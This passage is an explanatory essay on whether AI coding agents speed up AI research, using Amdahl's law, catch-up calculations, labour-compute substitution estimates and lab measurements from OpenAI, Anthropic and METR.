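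The last route is through tasks that a program can grade. A model that codes well can help build more of them by writing the software, planting a bug in it and preparing the tests. It can also practise on AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents can quickly test whether a change to a training method helped.

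Building practice tasks takes coding ability, and choosing tasks that would teach a model something useful takes scientific ability. How much a lab's other projects benefit depends on how far the training generalises. Chan and colleagues call that the key question, and they expect fields such as biology to rely more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. Brockman suggested to Kantrowitz that a capable model could grade writing using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do.

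### What a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose coding takes up 40% of research time and a new model makes it five times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours still needs 60 hours for everything else, but only 8 for the coding. It now takes 68 hours, so research as a whole is 100/68, or about 1.47, times as fast. If p is the share of research time that the tool affects and s is the speed-up on that share, the overall speed-up m is

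m = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster.

| Share of research time affected (p) | m if that share is 5 times as fast | m if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 5.00 | no limit |

If a coding tool can do 40% of the work, even an instant one would raise m only to 1.67. Widening the range of work the tool can do helps more than making it faster, and each equal increase in that range adds more than the last. At a fivefold speed-up, going from 20% to 40% adds 0.28 to m, while going from 80% to 100% adds 2.22. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the more a lab has automated, the larger the gains it gives up by holding back on further automation. That may be why labs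 keep working on the loop even when the early gains are small.

In the formula, p must be the share of time spent on coding before the tool arrived. In the example, coding takes only 8 of the 68 hours afterwards, or 12%, and using that figure would give an m of 1.1 instead of 1.47. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the model's work. If review adds 10 hours to the project, m falls to 1.28. But a researcher who works on a second project while agents work on the first gains more than the formula allows for.

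Nobody outside the labs knows p, but we can estimate it from what people say about m. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or a speed-up in people's work of about 40 times instead of four. The post's author thinks a fivefold speed-up would be enough. In the formula, Anthropic's figure implies that people's work accounts for about 51% of what sets the pace of research, and the author's implies about 63%. This modest difference in p produces an eightfold difference in the s needed to double progress. At a fourfold speed-up, Anthropic's p gives an m of about 1.6, and the author's gives about 1.9.

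### How long a lab takes to catch up

Diverting effort to coding costs a lab progress before it brings any. Suppose a lab diverts a fraction f of its effort for d months to build a coding tool, then puts everyone back on their old work at m times the old speed. Measure progress in months of work at the old speed. During the diversion the other work advances by (1 − f)d, and from then until month H it advances by m(H − d). Without the diversion it would have advanced by H. The lab has caught up when the two are equal:

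(1 − f)d + m(H − d) = H

H = d(1 + f/(m − 1))

Suppose a lab diverts half its effort for six months and m is 1.47. When the diversion ends, the lab's other work is three months behind. It then makes up 0.47 of a month every month, so it catches up after another 6.4 months, which makes H about 12.4 months. By month 24 the lab is about five and a half months ahead of where it would have been without the diversion.

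| Overall speed-up (m) | Months until the lab catches up (H) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 21 |
| 1.47 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 9 |

The case for moving effort to coding is weak if m is small. At 1.1, the lab needs three years to break even, by which time several generations of models will have been replaced. Amodei's estimate of a 15–20% speedup gives 21 to 26 months, and the 5% he remembered from half a year earlier gives five and a half years. Moving half a lab's effort to coding in mid-2025, purely to speed up research, was therefore a bad bet unless the lab expected the tools to improve quickly.

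Few labs would divert as much as half their effort. If a tenth of the effort had produced the same tool, H would be only 7.3 months. The formula also assigns the diverted effort no value beyond the tool, though a lab can sell a coding model. But the tool needs updating, and if that permanently takes a tenth of the lab's effort, H in the main example rises from 12.4 months to 15.3.

The biggest assumption by far is that everyone moved to coding later goes back. Suppose the writing team loses half its people and chips for good. With an m of 1.47, it works at 0.5 × 1.47, or about 0.74 times its old speed, and falls further behind every month. A team that permanently loses a fraction f of its effort needs an m of at least 1/(1 − f) to keep its old speed, or at least 2 in this case. Better coding tools can make up for a temporary loss to writing, but the acceleration argument doesn't ensure that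 the loss will be temporary.

### Buying or copying the tools instead

However, a lab that can buy or copy a good coding model can get the speed-up without diverting compute or researchers from other work.

If an equally good tool goes on sale in the month when the lab finishes its own, a competitor that kept all its people on other work can buy it and speed up by just as much. The lab then stays three months behind, and H is infinite. If the lab's tool is better than the one on sale, only the difference between them counts, so m − 1 in the formula becomes the lab's m minus the bought tool's m. With an m of 1.47 for the lab's tool and 1.3 for the bought one, the lab needs almost 24 months to catch up with the competitor.

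Copying works differently, because it doesn't slow the lab's return to its own original path. H is still 12.4 months. But labs also care about their position relative to rivals. If a rival gets the same tool free of charge c months after the lab does, the lab's eventual lead, in months of work, is

(m − 1)c − fd

In the main example, the lab's lead over its rival is 0.47c − 3 months, where c is the number of months the rival takes to copy the coding tool. The lab therefore gets ahead only if copying takes longer than 6.4 months. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate by Edwards and Emberson (2026) that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. If copying took four months, the lab would stay about 1.1 months behind the rival. The estimate is for models in general, so it's only a rough guide to how quickly rivals could copy a coding tool.

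A rival that has to build its own tool, rather than copy one for free, loses the same three months, but later. The first lab then keeps a lead of 0.47 months for every month of delay. OpenAI's long effort to catch up in real-world coding was closer to this case than to free copying.

Patel asked Amodei why, if coding models bring such large gains, the company with the best one does not get a lasting lead. He saw only the top labs changing places every few months. Amodei answered that a speed-up of 5% had been too small to notice and that the advantage was now gradually growing. He added that Anthropic is not perfect at stopping some other companies from using its models internally.

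The first answer is reasonable, and if it is right, the leading lab should start to widen its lead as m rises. Under the second, much of Patel's point holds, because Anthropic can't keep the gain to itself. Two of the four routes also conflict, since a lab has to sell a coding model widely to earn revenue from it, and wide sales make the model harder to keep from rivals. A lab can use a new model internally for a few months before releasing it, but that delays the revenue.

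Still, Amodei's answer also suggests that relying on buying tools is risky for a lab. Anthropic is trying to keep some rivals from using its tools, so those rivals may be unable to buy the best one. A lab that can buy it gets faster implementation, but its payments help fund the seller's next data centre.

### Whether each model helps more than the last

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the fourth step of the argument would make progress accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three numbers. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, which they put at about 1. The second is how much capabilities improve when algorithms do, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The third, how much research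 effort rises with capabilities, is mostly unknown. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, so the third number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points by which Claude improved between early 2025 and Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point was worth about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even lower. They also think the return has been rising.

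Their first number is disputed. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Clark, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for it from three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold drops from 15% to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. The data are too thin to be confident whether the labs are above or below the threshold. However, a diversion can be worthwhile even below the threshold if m is large enough and the lab has enough time to use it.

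Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose a training run costs 100 units, and AI can improve only the process that accounts for half of that cost. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the run costs 55 units. Another tenfold improvement brings the cost only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making inference more efficient, and some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, if chips already run a piece of code at 50% of their maximum efficiency, optimizing it can at most double its speed.

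They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones can improve quickly while the broad ones hardly change, so a lab could get much better at improving its algorithms without its models becoming much better at, say, writing.

Writing may also gain less because a coding tool helps its researchers less. They can build a method for grading stories in a day instead of a week, but they still have to wait for people to read the stories. If coding takes up only 20% of a writing project's time, compared with 40% elsewhere, making the coding five times faster gives an m of 1.19. After the same six-month diversion, writing would then need almost 22 months to catch up instead of 12.4.

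## How far limited compute reduces the gain

These catch-up times assume that a lab has chips for every extra experiment its researchers can now prepare. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips and each experiment uses 100 of them for a week, so the team can run ten experiments a week. If coding agents let it prepare 100 a week, it can still run only ten. It benefits from being able to pick the best ten of 100, but the gain is probably far less than tenfold.

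The compute-bottleneck objection to the acceleration argument is that limited compute reduces the gain. Researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. Tom Davidson, who disagrees with the objection, sets out a stronger form of it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In this form, each new idea takes more experiments to find once researchers have found the easy ones, so a lab with fixed compute slows down even if it wastes none.

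### A formula for trading labour against compute

Economists often describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, meaning the pace of progress. L is research labour from both people and agents, and C is the compute available for experiments. All three start at 1, so a Y of 2 means twice the original pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much labour matters at the start. The parameter r sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

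An elasticity near 0 means a lab needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. A very high elasticity means enough researchers could replace almost any number of chips. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, r is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = L^a × C^(1 − a).

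Now give the lab ten times the labour and the same compute, with a at 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.82

This is Amdahl's law again, with labour as the part that gets faster. Other elasticities give quite different results, especially as labour keeps growing.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
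| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The last column matters most for the question of whether AI research could explode. A lab deciding whether to favour coding this year faces much smaller gains, and at that size the elasticity hardly matters. If the speed-up of 1.47 in the earlier example applies only to labour, with compute fixed and a at 0.5, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.22 at an elasticity of 2. The lab that diverted half its effort for six months then needs 19 to 22 months to catch up, instead of 12.4.

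The weight a makes more difference. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, labour's share of research spending measures how much output responds to a small increase in labour. Staff accounted for about a quarter of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute. With a at 0.25, ten times the labour multiplies output by only 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.8 at 1 and 2.4 at 2. The 1.47 speed-up shrinks to about 1.1, and catching up takes around three years. MiniMax's figures are a rough guide, since they include compute for final training runs and staff who do no research, but a weight of 0.5 for labour looks high.

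### Two estimates that disagree

People debating how much limited compute would slow AI research at first had to borrow elasticities of substitution from other industries. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which by Davidson's calculation would cap AI research at about six times its current pace. Davidson was told that estimates from across the economy imply caps anywhere from 2 to 100 times the current pace.

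Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI labs. They reasoned that a lab trying to keep costs down buys more of whatever gets relatively cheaper. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and the lab responds by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. Eleven were from DeepMind and the rest were from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took headcounts from a commercial database, compute prices from chip rental rates, and wages from company accounts where available and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites.

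They fitted the data in two ways. The compute version uses the formula above and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. The experiments version replaces C with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless the lab can also run more of these large experiments.

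The two versions disagree because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training runs use a hundred times as many operations, a test at 1% of the largest size costs ten times as much as before. Labs bought much more compute per employee as its price fell, which suggests they were substituting compute for labor. But they also kept paying for large experiments as those became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests they can't do without such experiments.

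Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different parts of the data, and once with compute prices worked out differently.

| Data | Elasticity, compute version | Elasticity, experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. But an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, so pricing compute differently is enough to change the finding from substitutes to weak complements.

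The experiments version has a worse problem because it assumes a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You at Epoch AI later estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which suggests a ratio of research to training compute closer to nine to one. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true one had stayed constant, because the regression cancels it out. However, fixing the ratio also fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run, which is the input this version is supposed to study. The estimate instead reflects how headcount moved with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong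 if the ratio changed.

The data for the compute version are better. But adding training compute to the regression changes the elasticity enormously, which shouldn't happen if that version is right. The size of the largest models therefore probably affects how much compute research needs, though we can't tell by how much from these data. Both versions also treat all labour as equally skilled and assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. They therefore measure how well people substituted for compute, and AI agents may be better or worse substitutes.

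Later work hasn't settled the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and propose that labs give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress. Because that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be useful for estimating a, but not the elasticity, because few managers can judge research progress finely enough. With a at 0.5, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2.

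### Getting more from each chip

Davidson's main reply is that research needs experiments, and a lab can get more experiments out of the same chips.

One way researchers can work with limited compute is to run smaller experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the original papers behind 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in their open models. About half of the improvements needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took negligible computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips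 briefly, to test how well the chips worked together.

A frontier lab with a million H100-equivalents has enough chips for experiments this small. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed ideas and most later full-scale tests. Among the improvements that took significant computation, the amount used also rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper.

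Labs can also get more from limited compute by choosing experiments better and stopping the bad ones early. Suppose only one experiment in five is promising, and a good researcher can recognise the other four after a fifth of their run. Stopping those four reduces the average compute per experiment to 36% of a full run, so the same chips can handle 2.8 times as many. In the formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, this raises output from 1.8 to 4.3. But some good ideas start slowly, and a lab that stops every experiment with weak early results will miss them.

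Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. These are guesses from very few people, but they point to the effect of smarter workers, which economists' estimates leave out because they only compare having more workers with having fewer.

Better code can also get more work out of a chip. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. OpenAI reported larger gains from its model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Sol rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's mathematics on the chips. This and its other kernel work cut the cost of serving users by 20%.

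Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its draft model, a smaller model that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks those tokens all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. The changes made token generation over 15% more efficient.

OpenAI achieved these savings in serving, but some should carry over to research. Reinforcement learning also generates enormous numbers of tokens, and chips no longer needed for serving can run experiments. If a lab uses half its compute for serving, cutting that use by 20% frees a tenth of the total, at least until customer demand grows. Labs can't keep finding such savings indefinitely.

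Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. His estimate depends heavily on his belief that abundant labour could speed up research at least tenfold, which he bases on conversations with researchers about what they would do with it.

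He also says the exact value in his range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. That's true of a tenfold increase, where the formula gives 2.8 or 3.2. But for a thousandfold increase it gives 10 or 32, which already differ by a factor of about three.

### What small experiments miss

Small experiments are much less useful if the most valuable improvements work best in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this has often been true. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed, and model size hardly affected the result.

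The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and an extrapolation to the larger models of 2017 puts the gap at about 77 times. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023.

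Small experiments helped produce a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that labs should increase both equally. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. The two rules give similar results at those sizes but differ more as models grow, so a lab could have followed the wrong advice for years without seeing a problem in its small tests.

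These results also weaken one of Davidson's better arguments that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. But if algorithms looked more efficient partly because labs were using them in ever larger models, that steady progress doesn't show that fewer large experiments are enough.

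Still, Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage with models of under 30 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. They compared several sizes and looked at the trend, as labs already do. Small experiments can therefore reveal an improvement that matters mainly at scale, if the trend holds. It didn't in the Kaplan case, so labs still need some large tests before they commit to a final run.

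Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this history. Labs may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If their compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for different improvements.

Labs with little compute offer another test of how far talent can replace it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at companies with around a tenth of the leaders' compute and concludes that they probably can't make up the difference by being cleverer. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Smaller labs can cut the compute they need several-fold by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, but this mostly helps them follow the leaders.

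This fits the view that compute is hard to replace, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chips, because the leading labs may also have the best people. They pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

### Which skills are worth more when chips are short

Suppose a lab already has ten times its original labour, thanks to coding agents. It can now train its next model either to double research labour again, by writing ordinary code faster, or to make each chip go twice as far. With a at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

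| Elasticity | Output now | After doubling labour again | After making chips go twice as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

If labour and compute are complements, a lab with plenty of coding agents should care much more about writing efficient code and choosing experiments well than about writing ordinary code faster. If they are substitutes, it should keep adding labour. The evidence leans towards complements, mainly because large tests are hard to avoid altogether, but the estimates are too weak to rule out substitutes.

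Whether a lab gains more from faster coding or from saving compute can also change from month to month. After its security shutdown in July 2026, OpenAI had enough chips but too few experiments it could run, so faster coding would have been worth more than any saving in compute.

Models can save compute by writing efficient code or by choosing experiments well, and the first skill is easier to train. A program can check that a new kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes, so kernel writing suits reinforcement learning very well. OpenAI's models have improved at it quickly. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol scored 61.1% on one of the company's kernel tests, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5. Choosing experiments is much harder to train because it lacks quick feedback, but there is no obvious limit to how good models could get at it.

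Most customers want ordinary software, and relatively few write kernels or plan training runs. A lab that trains its coding model mainly for customers may therefore neglect the skills its own researchers need most. The lab can spend the revenue from customers on more chips, but those take a long time to arrive.

Saving compute also helps teams that have lost chips more than faster coding does. If a better kernel frees a tenth of a lab's compute, managers can give some of it to the writing or video teams. An agent that writes experiments faster is much less useful to a team that has lost half its chips, because the team can't run the extra experiments.

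### Agents need chips too

So far, the extra labour has been free, but agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a lab moves some of its research compute to agents, and every 1% it moves adds half as much labour as the whole human staff provides. With a at 0.5, output changes as follows:

| Research compute used for agents | Output at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
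|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab does best with about a tenth of its research compute on agents. Putting half on agents leaves it slightly worse off than using none, because it has a huge amount of labour but too few chips left for experiments. At an elasticity of 2, stopping at a tenth would miss most of the possible gain. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a lab would want to know the elasticity before it expands its use of agents very far.

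In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold. The company didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%, or the final share would be more than 100%. If it started at 0.1%, for example, it reached 10%.

Economic research offers little guidance on how to divide compute between running AI agents and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs, but found no data on how much labs spend on running agents for research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute that runs AI researchers, but leaves the experimental bottleneck and the division between the two uses to future work.

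A lab could let its teams find the balance by giving each team a single compute budget for both agents and experiments. A team working on kernels, whose tests are short, would probably use a lot of its budget on agents, while a team testing new architectures at scale would keep most of its budget for training runs. If only experiments counted against the budget, researchers would have an incentive to run too many agents.

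## What labs have measured about faster research

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than the coding agents they directed. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The extra hours are evidence of faster research only if they produce working code, finished tasks and useful experiments, and eventually better models. Measurements of the finished models are the most direct evidence, but they also depend on many things besides coding agents.

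### Agent use

OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Running time is a loose measure of work, because an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends all night fixing a serious bug.

Spending has grown even faster. OpenAI calculates it by valuing its agents' tokens at the prices it charges customers. The figures up to August come from Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart for the median researcher, and the last figure comes from OpenAI's second post on research acceleration, in November.

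| Month in 2026 | Median agent use per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| February | close to $0 |
| April | about $50 |
| June | about $150 |
| August | about $600 |
| October | $2,400 |

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. In August, users at the 90th percentile were already above $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, reported top researchers using $23,000 a day.

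Researchers probably get some benefit from agents, since they use them this much. But if tokens don't count against a researcher's own compute budget, she will also use agents for jobs that are barely worth doing.

OpenAI sorted its agents' work by a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs.

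The troubleshooting seems to save other people's time too. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence is modest but fairly convincing, because nobody had a reason to influence these numbers.

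### Code written

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

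If an engineer spends half her week coding and the other half planning and reviewing, cutting her coding time to zero would only double the code she can produce, as long as each line still needs as much planning and review. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now put much less other work into each line, or that they write a lot of code that nobody used to think worth writing. The twofold limit came up in a discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa was trying to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

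Some of the new code clearly wouldn't have been written without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would otherwise not have been done, so they were useful but didn't save four years of work.

Claude's code also seems to have improved. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

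### Staff estimates and METR's trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

METR has long been sceptical of such surveys. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research showing that people are poor judges of their own gains from AI.

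In the best-known study, a randomised trial from 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

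The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may matter more. They thought they needed 0.8 times as long with AI but actually needed 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, which is still large. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

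METR repeated the trial with newer tools and more developers. AI appeared to cut the time tasks took by about 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the gain.

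By July, METR (2026) considered it very difficult to measure accurately in an experiment how much AI tools speed people up, because fewer people will agree to work without the tools as they improve. METR also has self-reported gains of around twofold, which it treats as cautiously as Anthropic's.

### Tasks completed

OpenAI's agents do many research tasks without help. OpenAI estimates that when researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

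Agents that fail more often than they succeed can still save time. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to do a task, or 45 minutes to hand it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed compared with doing it herself |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.06 hours | 0.98 |
| 25% | 3.00 hours | 1.00 |
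| 46% | 2.37 hours | 1.27 |
| 79% | 1.38 hours | 2.17 |

With these numbers, giving every such task to an agent would have wasted a little time in March and saved a fifth of her time on them in October. The break-even point depends heavily on the 45 minutes spent handing over and checking each task. If that took only 15 minutes, even a 23% success rate would save time. A failed attempt may leave her something useful to build on, but a failure she doesn't notice could waste far more than three hours.

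Longer tasks usually need human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI had another agent judge each outcome and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, the published success rates were too high.

Anthropic reports a much higher figure, with Claude succeeding on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Comparing the two figures doesn't show which company has the better agents, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. Anthropic also uses another copy of Claude to decide whether each session succeeded.

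### Experiments run

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown a lot. August was also unusual because researchers were replacing restricted Astra experiments with others. A simple count also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long run on a thousand chips.

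Anthropic tests how well each new Claude model can run one kind of experiment. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

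Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and shouldn't be taken as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other is more useful, since they all started from the same code.

METR ran a similar test on code that was already highly optimized. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time to 85.56 seconds. METR had agents start from that record and compared their results with what people would have achieved for the same money. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contestants that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

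An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which people become better value than the agent. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000 for the models it tested. At $2,500 for each 1% speedup in training, a $3,000 horizon means the best agent kept up with people only until it had made training about 1.2% faster.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge. METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically sped up progress on NanoGPT, but that people and agents together might do much better.

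Anthropic's result and METR's are compatible, because the same agent can make wasteful code 52 times as fast and hardly improve code that experts have spent years tuning. A lab has both kinds, since the code for its final training run is probably closer to NanoGPT, while a researcher's first draft of a new experiment may be very wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's runs, partly because METR's setup was inefficient, so cheaper agents would have reduced the bill much less than cheaper experiments.

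Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, like the data mixture in the earlier example that looked better only in small tests. If this problem is common, a lab could run far more successful experiments without getting a much better model.

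### Capability gained

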